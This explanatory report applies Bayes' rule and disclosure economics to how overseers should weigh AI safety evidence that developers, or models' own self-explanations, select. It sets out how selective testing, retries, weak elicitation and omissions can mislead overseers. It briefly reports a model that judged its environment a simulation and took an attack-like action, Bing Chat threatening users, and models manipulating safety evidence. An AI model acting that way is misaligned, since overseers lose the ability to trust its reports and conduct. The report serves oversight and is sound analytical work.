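# How overseers should update on safety evidence selected by the party being overseen

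## What changes when the party being overseen picks the evidence?

Overseeing an AI system means judging whether it is safe enough to train, release or rely on. Regulators, auditors, business customers and members of the public all do this, and most of them depend on evidence that the system's developer produced and chose to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld its bad findings. Developers who let outside assessors see private material can still influence the timing and scope of the assessment and how much of it becomes public.

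In this report, the overseer is whoever has to judge safety, and the overseen party is whoever is being judged and also supplies the evidence. A developer is an overseen party when outsiders judge its safety. Inside the company, the developer is the overseer and its model is the overseen party, because staff rely partly on what the model writes about its reasoning and conduct. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a self-imposed set of rules on catastrophic risk, warns that models used heavily inside AI companies may get the chance to manipulate the evidence for safety.

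The two relationships can stack. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives has posted a follow-up letter to Anthropic about incidents during the company's model evaluations. The earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three months in 2026. Anthropic says its model Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The letter's senders had specifically asked about evidence other than transcripts, but they had to work with the developer's account of the model's account.

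### System cards, framework reports and self-explanations

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) distinguishes model cards, which cover a single model, from system cards, which cover a whole system that may combine several models, but people now use both names for the same document. The card that Anthropic published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity skills, the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) and its welfare. A later card is over 200 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

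A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear. A framework report describes how the developer applied that policy. Anthropic's version is the Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months instead of with each release. It includes test results and the company's reasoning about the overall level of risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

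A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it acted as it did. It includes the reasoning the model writes before answering and its replies to questions about its conduct. Courts, customers and employees can punish a company for a false statement in the other two kinds of document, but nothing comparable keeps a model's account of itself true.

### Five ways to shape a record without a false statement

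The simplest way to select evidence is not to run a test. The resulting gap may be unplanned. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that many of AI's effects on society are hard to study in a laboratory, and that a policy which waits for evidence will neglect them for that reason alone. Sometimes a developer openly decides to leave a risk out of scope. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outsider's commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that the core threat models exclude cyber risks, though he understands the argument that such risks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

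A developer can also run the test but design it to produce a favourable result. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, give an example from 111 trials of a US energy-saving programme. The early trials tended to take place at sites where the programme had large effects, and the effects declined at later sites, so the early trials were a poor guide to the country as a whole. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer can most obviously influence the result through elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to perform at its best. If testers make only a weak attempt to get a model to design a weapon, the result will usually be reassuring.

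The party being overseen can also test repeatedly and report only the results it likes. *P-values* (2016), a short guide to the misuse of statistical significance, includes among its examples researchers who analyse an experiment midway and researchers who stop exploring the data once they find a significant result. AI developers have many opportunities to do this because a model goes through many versions before release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, therefore includes a question about whether the developer ran the same evaluation on earlier versions and left those runs out.

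Separately, a developer can leave out a result, even after a single run, or leave out an incident. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on aggressive personas and threatened its users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

Framing changes how readers interpret a result they can see. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) describes how companies test a model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make claims about "reasoning" in general. Safety claims can be overstated in the same way. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based its conclusion about a whole category of risk primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. A developer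 can also overwhelm readers with figures that have little to do with actual safety, a practice that *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses as "safetywashing".

An investigator can catch a lie by checking the record against the world, but checking individual statements will not expose a party that misleads by omission, because every statement it makes is true. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) presents a mathematical model in which a propagandist misleads policy makers without fraud, purely by choosing which genuine results they see. The propagandist does better by spending a research budget on small studies, because their results scatter more widely around the truth and so include more misleading ones to choose from.

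A party can select evidence without meaning to mislead. The propagandist model also has a version in which journalists mislead people while trying to be fair. Habit is one cause of such selection. In *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (2020), an interview study, one researcher guessed that knowing negative results cannot be published "sort of unconsciously, alters your actions". Haste is another cause, and Mowshowitz expects developers to rationalise as they rush to release. A third is secrecy, often for good reason. Anthropic's policy lets it redact a Risk Report to obey the law, protect intellectual property or personal privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public, though Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. NTIA complains that when developers each choose their own format, readers cannot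 distinguish obfuscation from things the developer does not know.

Whether the selection depends on the result matters more to the overseer than the motive behind it. A team that leaves out failed tests from habit skews the record as much as one that does so deliberately. If a lawyer removes a page for reasons unrelated to whether the model passed, the missing page is no evidence either way. Motive does matter once the overseer starts correcting for the selection, because a deliberate selector will adapt and one who was merely hurried probably won't.

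### Bayes' rule with a selection rule

Bayes' rule describes how a new observation should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. Even odds, 1 to 1, are a probability of 50%; odds of 4 to 1 are 80%. The rule is:

odds of "safe" after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. A ratio above 1 should raise the overseer's confidence that the system is safe, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged.

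The overseer has observed a developer's report of a pass, published under some procedure, rather than the pass itself. So the overseer has to ask how probable it is that this report would have appeared if the model were safe, and how probable if it were unsafe. The procedure that decides what reaches the overseer is the selection rule, and the overseer cannot calculate the ratio of these two probabilities without some assumption about that rule.

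*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an example in which a coin is equally likely to be biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. The same report supports opposite conclusions depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker settled on those three flips in advance, each head doubles the odds that the coin is heads-biased, making them 8 to 1. If the speaker's rule was to report every head and no tails, then the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 for a tails-biased coin.

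Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, work out when it is safe to update only on the fact that a statement is true, ignoring how the speaker chose it. One of their examples is an old puzzle in which two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and a does not know which. The jailer knows, and will tell a the name of one of the other two who is going to die. He names c. Before this, a's chance of dying was 2/3. If the jailer names c whenever he truthfully can, it is now 1/2. If he tosses a coin whenever he has a choice, it is still 2/3. If he names c only when he has no alternative, a is certain to die, because the jailer would otherwise have named b. Updating only on the fact that c will die gives 1/2, which is right only for the first of these policies. In general, this way of updating works only when the speaker was equally likely to make the statement in every situation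 in which it is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it does not often hold. It is unlikely to hold for a developer who prefers to publish good news.

### A toy test

Suppose a safe model passes a safety test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model passes it with probability 0.2. (Real models are not simply safe or unsafe, but treating them that way makes the arithmetic easier.) The developer runs the test exactly once and shows the overseer the result only if the model passed. The overseer knows all this.

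A pass then appears with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Silence has probability 0.1 if the model is safe and 0.8 if it is unsafe, a ratio of 1/8. An overseer who starts at even odds should therefore put the probability that the model is safe at 82% after a pass and 11% after silence. One who starts at 10% reaches only 33% after a pass.

These are the same ratios that the overseer would get from a developer who published everything, because under this rule silence can only come from a failure. Economists build on this observation in an argument called unraveling. An overseer who updates on passes but ignores silence will overestimate safety on average. Starting from 50%, such an overseer will see a pass 55% of the time and move to 82%, and will otherwise stay at 50%. These estimates average 67.5%, although only half of the models are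 safe. An overseer who also updates on silence averages the correct 50%.

Small changes to the selection rule change the ratios, and not always downwards:

| What the developer does | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the test once, shows only a pass | 4.5 | 1/8 |
| Runs it only half the time, by chance; shows only a pass | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| Always runs it if the model is safe, half the time if unsafe; shows only a pass | 9 | 1/9 |
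| Produces a pass whatever the truth | 1 | does not occur |

In the second row, haste or a tight budget decides whether the developer runs the test. Silence becomes much weaker evidence of a problem because the developer may have skipped the test for reasons unrelated to safety. In the third row, a developer with private doubts about a model sometimes avoids the test. Surprisingly, a pass from this developer is stronger evidence of safety than a pass from one who always runs the test, because the decision to run it reflects some of what the developer knew.

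Di Tillio and colleagues find a related effect in their model of drug trials, where a researcher seeks approval from an evaluator who anticipates manipulation. An evaluator who demands strong evidence before approving loses if the researcher secretly picks an unrepresentative sample or reports selectively, but gains if the researcher uses private information to choose which patients get the treatment. Manipulation can therefore leave the evaluator better informed, though it would be rash to count on this. The result requires an evaluator who understands what the researcher is doing.

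The same calculation applies to the other ways of shaping a record. Favourable design makes an unsafe model more likely to pass. If the test is so easy that this probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the likelihood ratio for a pass falls from 4.5 to 1.125. Framing changes the question, so that the overseer applies a ratio of 4.5 for "this model cannot do this task" to the claim "this model is safe".

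It would be a mistake to dismiss a developer's evidence just because the developer chose it. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse for ignoring anything unwelcome. Mowshowitz's reading of the August Risk Report is closer to the right approach. The report contained much bad news that Anthropic was not obliged to disclose, and Mowshowitz still came away somewhat reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That condition is an assumption about how Anthropic chose what to disclose, and the reassurance is justified only to the extent that the assumption is.

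The overseer usually doesn't know which selection rule the developer used and has to spread probability over several. Suppose it is equally likely that the developer ran the toy test once or would have produced a pass whether or not the model was safe, for instance by repeating the test until it passed. The probability of seeing a pass is then 0.95 if the model is safe (the average of 0.9 and 1) and 0.6 if it is unsafe (the average of 0.2 and 1), a ratio of about 1.6. Averaging the two rules' ratios, 4.5 and 1, would give 2.75, which is far too high. A pass is more likely if the developer would have produced one regardless than if the developer ran the test once, so seeing a pass should also make the overseer more suspicious that the result was guaranteed.

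An overseer who cannot put rough probabilities on the rules might take the worst-case approach in *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), which treats the problem as a game between a quizmaster who chooses what to reveal and a contestant who must update on it. In the toy test, a pass would then count for nothing unless the overseer could rule out a developer who produces a pass whatever the truth. If the overseer could establish that there was only one run, a pass would count for the full 4.5.

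## When should an overseer read silence as bad news?

The toy test treated the developer's selection rule as fixed. Real developers consider how people will interpret what they publish, and one that expects silence to look bad has a reason to disclose. In 1981 two economists independently showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who is free to withhold any information will end up disclosing all of it.

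### The unraveling argument

Suppose a safety test gives a score from 1 (dangerous) to 4 (very safe), and outsiders consider the four scores equally likely. The developer knows its model's score and can publish it or stay silent, but can't publish a false one. It wants outsiders to think as well of the model as possible.

The argument runs from the top down, as in Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 13*. If nobody published, outsiders would put a silent model at the average, 2.5. A developer with a 4 does better than that by publishing. Once outsiders expect this, they know a silent model has at most a 3, so their estimate falls to 2. Now a developer with a 3 does better by publishing. That lowers the average for silent models to 1.5, so a developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only developers with a 1 remain, and they gain nothing by staying silent, because outsiders now infer that a silent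 model has a 1.

The scores don't have to be equally likely. If the owners of any group of different scores all stay silent, outsiders can't tell them apart and give them all the same estimate, which is some average of the group. The best score is above that average, so its owner would gain by publishing, and the group won't all stay silent. The argument also works on a continuous scale. Jiang's *Module 4* starts with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the estimate for a silent firm falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on towards zero.

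Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extends the argument to statements that are true but vague. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller, who knows how many are in it, labels it "at least six". Buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". They can infer this without any past experience of the seller. By the same logic, if a developer says only that a model scored "below our danger threshold", the overseer should suspect that it scored just below the threshold.

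Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. An overseer can sensibly read the summary of a very long system card the same way. If a developer highlights its ten best results from forty comparable tests, the other thirty are no better than the weakest of the ten.

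Unraveling depends on five assumptions:

- Outsiders can verify what the developer publishes.
- Publishing is free.
- Outsiders know that the developer has the result.
- They know what the developer wants them to believe.
- They are sceptical enough to hold silence against it.

The unraveling argument applies only when the audience can verify claims. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Any doctor can say that, so patients learn nothing from whether a doctor makes the claim. "We tested the model extensively and have no serious concerns" is the same sort of claim. The argument also doesn't apply to a model's explanation of itself, since nothing forces the model to tell the truth. And it fails if readers take silence at face value, a possibility that experimenters have studied in the laboratory.

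The other three assumptions need more attention, because they fail in different ways for different missing tests.

### Did the developer have a result to hide?

Milgrom admits that the basic model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." AI overseers can rarely verify this. If a system card has no result for some test, the developer may have gotten a bad result or may never have run the test.

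Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that they could release without harming the business. One explanation is that investors aren't sure the manager has any such information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

Let a model's safety be a number x, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability q, which does not depend on x, the developer has tested the model and knows x. Otherwise it knows no more than outsiders do and can't prove that it doesn't know x. Let t be outsiders' estimate of x when the developer stays silent. A developer that knows x will publish x if x is above t and otherwise stay silent.

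The silent models therefore come from two groups. Untested models make up a share 1 − q of all models, and their average safety is 1/2. Models with a hidden result make up a share qt, and their average safety is t/2. For the outsiders' estimate to be correct, t must equal the average over both groups:

t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² = (1 − q)(1 − 2t). Adding (1 − q)t² to both sides gives t² = (1 − q)(1 − t)², and taking square roots gives:

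t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

The table shows the results. The last column is for the earlier toy test, with even starting odds and a developer that publishes only passes.

| Chance that the developer has a result (q) | Estimate after silence (t) | Share of silent developers hiding a result | Toy test: chance that a silent developer's model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% | 38% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% | 19% |
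| 99% | 0.09 | 90% | 12% |

Silence is always somewhat bad news in this model, because t is always below the average of 0.5. But it is the worst possible news only if outsiders are certain that the developer has a result. Even a 1% chance that the developer has no result raises the estimate from 0 to 0.09. Jiang describes the investors in this model as giving silent managers some benefit of the doubt, which managers with bad news exploit.

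So the overseer should first look for evidence that the missing test was run. Suppose a system card gives no result for a test of whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. If the card for the previous model included that test, or the developer promised in its safety framework to run it for every release, q is close to 1 and the missing result is very bad news. If an academic group proposed the test a month ago, q might be 10%. In the toy test, silence would then lower the chance that the model is safe from 50% to only 48%.

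An overseer who knows that the developer ran a test still can't be sure that silence means a bad result, because the test may have been inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) gives the example of a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller who learns that the product is bad keeps quiet and passes for one whose test was inconclusive. Claims of ignorance are generally hard to check. The paper opens with Alberto Gonzales, then US Attorney General, who told senators 64 times in a four-hour hearing in 2007 that he could not recall the answer.

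A developer's later disclosure can reveal that it had been withholding results. Jung and Kwon point out that investors may learn bad news from another source, and the manager then releases information showing that things are not as bad as they feared. The manager evidently had this information all along. Suppose outside researchers report that a model is dangerously good at hacking, and within days the developer publishes an older, milder result of its own. The overseer has learned that this developer withholds mediocre results, and should use a higher q for the other gaps in its record.

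### What would it have cost to publish?

In other cases nobody doubts that the result exists. Smith suggests in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the cost of disclosure is then the likelier explanation for silence. The standard model of this comes from Robert Verrecchia (1983). Suppose that every developer has tested its model, safety is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing costs the developer c on the same scale.

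A developer that publishes a score x at cost c ends up with x − c. One that stays silent gets the average score of all silent models, which is T/2 if developers stay silent below some cut-off T. A developer at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so T − c = T/2. This gives T = 2c, and the estimate after silence is c. With a cost of 0.1, developers publish scores above 0.2, and silent models average 0.1. With a cost of 0.3, they publish only scores above 0.6. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody publishes, so silence carries no information.

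Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's that the cut-off for disclosure falls as a firm's information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more. A missing result from a rigorous test should therefore worry an overseer more than one from a crude test.

For tests of dangerous capabilities, the most respectable reason for silence is security. A detailed account of how a model helped testers towards a weapon might also help a criminal. This weakens the inference that silence is bad news, but only for material that is dangerous to publish. Security can justify leaving out the prompts and the model's answers, but seldom whether the model passed.

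It also matters whether the cost of disclosure depends on the result. Suppose everyone knows that the developer ran the toy test, and a security reviewer blocks half of all results, whatever they show. After silence, the chance that the model is safe is 38%, the same as if the developer had tossed a coin to decide whether to run the test. If the reviewer instead blocks only failures, the chance is 11%, the same as with no reviewer, because the developer would not have published failures anyway. Smith mentions the common criticism that the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model does not vary with the firm's value. That criticism is serious here because the accounts that are most hazardous to publish will usually come from the models that did best at the hazardous task. An overseer should therefore often treat "we can't publish this for security reasons" as somewhat bad news.

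Firms can also have commercial reasons to withhold good news. Smith explains that they tend to do so when the news would also help their competitors, and a developer with a new and effective safety technique might be in that position. Hotz and Xiao show that a firm with a high-quality product may not disclose its quality even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can set off a price war.

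### Why a developer might hide good news

In all the cut-off models above, the developers with the best results publish. But people with good news sometimes stay silent too, because boasting can itself look bad. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) reports that among economics faculty in one US state, 6 of 128 in departments with doctoral programmes used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 in departments without them.

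Their explanation needs a receiver who already knows a little about the sender. Let quality again run evenly from 0 to 1, and let anyone with a quality of at least 0.4 hold a certificate that says so. The receiver also forms a private impression, which is favourable with a probability equal to the sender's quality. If nobody shows the certificate, a receiver estimates the sender's quality at 2/3 after a favourable impression and 1/3 after an unfavourable one. A sender of quality 0.4 who says nothing can then expect an estimate of 0.47, and a sender of quality 1 can expect 0.67. If receivers would assume that anyone who showed the certificate had barely qualified for it, showing it would lead to an estimate of only 0.4, so nobody shows it.

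When the private impression is better at picking out the very best senders, those senders can also countersignal, which means they stay silent while weaker senders disclose. In one of Harbaugh and To's examples, senders between 0.4 and 0.87 show the certificate, and those above 0.87 rely on their reputation. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in these examples, so what an overseer should infer from silence depends on what people have come to expect. Everyone who qualifies will show the certificate if it is hard enough to get (above 0.5 in the first example), if grades are fine enough, or if people expected little of the sender.

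A well-regarded developer that leaves out an easy test may therefore have nothing to hide. This doesn't apply to a hard test, and it applies to an easy one only if overseers have some independent impression of the model. Millions of users can give them an impression of its everyday behaviour, but can tell them little about whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

A developer may also hold back a good result to avoid setting a precedent. Publishing a test result this year shows that it has the test. If it then says nothing about its next model, outsiders will be much more confident that it is hiding something. In the Dye model, raising q, the probability that the developer has a result, from 50% to 99% lowers the estimate after silence from 0.41 to 0.09. A developer that is unsure how its next model will do may therefore give up some credit now to keep q low.

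Legal penalties for hiding bad news can make silence a good sign. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a firm that can be sued for hiding bad news, and in their model this threat makes the firm disclose good news less often. If a developer would probably be caught and heavily penalized for concealing a serious incident, an overseer could take some comfort from hearing nothing.

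In these cases, outsiders may not know what the developer wants them to believe. AI developers have several audiences, and the same high score on a hacking test may alarm a regulator and impress a customer. Hummel and colleagues show that when receivers are unsure whether the sender is informed, some preferences lead senders to hide both extremes and reveal only moderate results. An overseer who assumes that every missing score was alarming could then update in the wrong direction, as well as by the wrong amount.

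### Choosing not to find out

So far we have assumed that luck decides whether the developer has a result. But developers decide which tests to run, and may prefer not to know. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that, paradoxically, a seller will decline to test only if disclosure is mandatory.

An example in Georgiadis's notes shows why. A good model is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and half of all models are good. Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that tests gets 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. A developer that doesn't test also gets 0.5, because outsiders know it isn't hiding anything. Testing therefore brings no gain on average, so even a small cost would deter a developer from doing it.

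When disclosure is voluntary, a developer can publish a good test result (1) and hide a bad one (0). Suppose the two results are equally likely and outsiders think half of developers test. They will value a model with no published result at 1/3. A developer that tests then gets 1 half the time and 1/3 the other half, an average of 2/3, compared with 1/3 for not testing, so developers want to test. As more of them do, silence looks worse. If testing is free, every developer ends up testing, and outsiders value a model with no published result at 0.

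AI developers are formally free to leave out many results, but they may still act as though they had to disclose them, and so avoid running some tests. A safety framework can commit a developer to hold back a model that crosses a danger threshold, and the developer can only learn that the model has crossed it by testing. Results also leak, and courts can order companies to hand them over. An overseer should therefore not assume that a developer ran an obvious test just because skipping it would have been foolish.

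When a developer avoids a test, that is bad news about the model only if the developer's staff already had doubts about it. A regulator can refuse to approve the model either way, because even if an untested model is no worse than average, an average model may not be safe enough.

### The worst case or the benefit of the doubt

Some overseers will want to treat every gap as the worst case, reasoning that a developer with a good result would have shown it. Others will want to leave their estimate unchanged until they see evidence of a problem. Both attitudes change what developers do, as the Dye model with q = 90% shows.

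If the overseer assumes that silent developers' models score 0, every developer with a result will publish it. Only the 10% that never tested will stay silent, and their models average 0.5, so the estimate is too low. If the overseer instead assumes a score of 0.5, every developer with a result below 0.5 will hide it. More than half of all developers will then be silent, and their models will average 0.30, so the estimate is too high. Only an estimate of 0.24 matches the average score of the silent developers' models once developers have responded to it.

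There is a strong case for the harsh reading as a policy, even where it is wrong as a belief. It brings out every result that exists, and developers it misjudges can clear themselves by running the test. It also loses little accuracy in Verrecchia's model. With a publication cost of 0.1, treating silence as a 0 lowers the cut-off for publishing from 0.2 to 0.1, and the models with unpublished results then average 0.05, close to the assumed 0. The policy is a good one when testing and publishing are easy, but it unfairly punishes small developers that have no safe way to run the test and developers whose results would give real help to an attacker.

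An overseer should believe the worst when the developer certainly has a clear result, could publish at least a verifiable pass or fail with almost no expense or harm to itself, and wants to look safe to an audience it knows is sceptical. The overseer should leave its estimate unchanged only when the silence has nothing to do with the result. That happens if the developer has neither a result nor any private doubts, or if publishing would be so expensive or harmful to the developer that no developer would do it.

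Most missing tests fall between these two, and the overseer may know q only roughly and not know the developer's rule at all. There is still a limit to how pessimistic the overseer should be. Smith notes, citing work by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, that the equilibrium estimate in the Dye model is the lowest that any disclosure policy could produce. If there is a 90% chance that the developer has a result, and whether it tested doesn't depend on how safe the model is, then 0.24 is the lowest estimate the overseer can justify from silence alone.

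An overseer can also ask the developer whether it ran the test. Unraveling works much better on this question than on the result itself, because the developer certainly knows the answer, can give it with almost no effort and without revealing dangerous details, and risks punishment for lying if the records come out. A developer that never ran the test would want to say so, since outsiders would then stop suspecting it of hiding a bad result. If the developer refuses to answer, the overseer should assume that it ran the test.

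## How much is a favourable result worth when the developer chose it?

A selective record contains favourable results as well as gaps, and the overseer has to decide how much to believe those results. In the toy test, which 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass, a published pass had a likelihood ratio of 4.5. That figure assumed the developer ran the test exactly once.

### One pass out of how many?

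Suppose instead that the developer runs the test k times, that the tries are independent, and that it publishes one pass if it gets any. The overseer then sees a pass unless every try fails. A safe model fails k times in a row with probability 0.1^k and an unsafe one with probability 0.8^k, so:

likelihood ratio of a published pass = (1 − 0.1^k) / (1 − 0.8^k)

| Tries (k) | Safe models that yield a pass | Unsafe models that yield a pass | Ratio | Chance of safety, from even odds |
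|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.75 | 73% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 1.12 | 53% |

Safe models hardly need the extra tries, so nearly all the benefit goes to unsafe ones. By ten tries the pass is almost worthless.

An overseer can still learn from a test run five times if the developer reports every result. If the model passes all five and the overseer knows there were only five, each pass multiplies the odds by 4.5, for a total factor of 4.5^5, or about 1,845. If the developer reports one pass and four failures, the factor is 4.5 × (1/8)^4, or about 1/910. The developer could truthfully say "the model passed" in both cases, so the overseer can't distinguish them from that statement alone.

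Failure to report a pass is also stronger evidence against safety when the developer has made more attempts. If overseers know that a developer tried five times and it still reports no pass, the likelihood ratio is (1/8)^5, or 1/32,768.

This all assumes that the tries are independent. If a model behaves identically every time, rerunning the test adds no evidence, so one pass picked from ten and ten passes out of ten are each still worth 4.5.

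The overseer usually doesn't know k, and has to average the probabilities of seeing a pass over the possible values. Suppose that after each failure the developer tries again with probability g and otherwise gives up. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance P of ending up with a pass satisfies P = p + (1 − p)gP, which gives P = p / (1 − g(1 − p)). The ratio for a published pass is therefore:

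4.5 × (1 − 0.8g) / (1 − 0.1g)

If a developer retries failed tests half the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.8. If it retries 90% of the time (g = 0.9), the ratio falls to 1.4. If it always retries until it passes, a pass is no evidence of safety.

Doubt about the selection rule also limits how much any favourable report can be worth. If there is a 1% chance that the developer would have produced the report whether or not the model was safe, then an unsafe model yields it at least 1% of the time, and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100. For five straight passes, the ratio falls from 1,845 to about 58. Beyond that point, the overseer learns little from more passes but a lot from finding out how the developer chose them.

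### Scores instead of passes

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that a hand-picked result can be at least as informative as a random one when the overseer sees the score and knows how many scores the developer chose from.

In the simplest version of their model, a score is the true quality plus random noise, and the evaluator sees either one random score or the highest of k. Suppose unsafe models have a true quality of 0, safe ones have a true quality of 2, and the overseer sets its cut-off so that 10% of unsafe models get through. The table shows the share of safe models it wrongly rejects.

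| Shape of the noise | One random score | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24% | 1% |
| Gumbel | 46% | 46% |
| Exponential | 26% | 45% |

Selection pushes every score up, and an overseer who expects this raises the cut-off to compensate (from 1.28 to 2.31 in the normal case). How informative a favourable result is then depends on whether the selected scores are more or less spread out than random ones. Under normal noise, very high values are so rare that best-of-ten scores bunch together, with a standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 1. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, so selection raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.24.

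Gumbel noise is the boundary case, where selection neither helps nor hurts the overseer. The probability that a single draw of the noise falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). For the best of k draws it is exp(−k·e^(−x)), which is the same curve shifted right by log k. The overseer can subtract log k and learn as much as from a single unselected draw. In general, if F(x) is the probability that the noise falls below x, a larger k always helps the overseer when log(−log F) is concave and always hurts when it is convex. Loosely, selection helps when the noise's upper tail is thinner than the Gumbel's.

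The comparison is between one selected score and one random score. Seeing all ten scores would be better than either, unless reading them takes too long. Di Tillio and colleagues mention a French examination for teaching posts in which candidates draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. The examiners save time by testing one subject instead of two, and they know that the candidate chose from two options (k = 2).

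An overseer that doesn't expect selection gets none of this benefit in the example. If it keeps the cut-off at 1.28 while the developer picks the best of ten, it lets through 65% of unsafe models instead of 10%. Overseers also have good reason to ask for scores, because if the developer reports only that the model scored "above 1.28", the overseer can't apply a stricter cut-off and the same 65% get through.

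A developer might instead publish any score above some threshold. Di Tillio and colleagues find that when the noise is normally distributed, this practice harms the evaluator, even if the evaluator knows the threshold.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in a working-paper version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, also consider an evaluator who is unsure of k. This uncertainty tends to hurt the evaluator, though with normal noise and an equal chance that k is 1 or 2, the evaluator often still does better than with a random score. Wider uncertainty can eliminate the gain. In the example above, if k is equally likely to be 1 or 10 and the overseer can't tell which, it wrongly rejects 26% of safe models, slightly more than with one random score. If it knew k each time, it would wrongly reject about 12% on average.

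Under some patterns of uncertainty about the number of tries, a very high score can be worse news than a moderately high one because it suggests that the developer tried very many times. The developer would then be tempted to hold back its best score. An unsuspecting evaluator can also end up better off, but only if it was so inclined to reject that its cut-off was already very high.

The developer doesn't necessarily gain from this selection. Because the overseer can't see k, the developer is always tempted to run a few more tries, but an overseer who expects them discounts the result accordingly. With Gumbel noise, the extra tries don't change either side's decisions, and the developer still pays for them. It would then be better off if it could prove that it ran the test only once.

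An overseer will rarely know the shape of the upper tail of an AI test's noise, so it shouldn't count on selection working in its favour. It can ask the developer for k and the other scores.

### Showing some tests and leaving out others

A system card usually reports many tests, and the developer can also choose which ones to include. Jiang works through a 1994 model by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which the reader should be sceptical of what the sender discloses as well as what it leaves out.

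Imagine six grades of attack on a model's safeguards, each harder than the last. Every model withstands grade 1, and the highest grade that a model can withstand is equally likely to be any of the six. The developer has tried each grade with probability θ, and reports that the model withstood grade 3. Grossman's apple buyer would conclude that it withstands exactly grade 3. Shin's reader allows for the possibility that the developer never tried grade 4:

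chance that grade 3 is the limit = 1 / [1 + (1 − θ) + (1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)³]

This is 90% when θ = 0.9 and 53% when θ = 0.5. A reader who believed the developer reports everything it knows would put it at 25%, because such a developer would have mentioned any failure. The same claim is much weaker evidence when the developer almost certainly tried grade 4.

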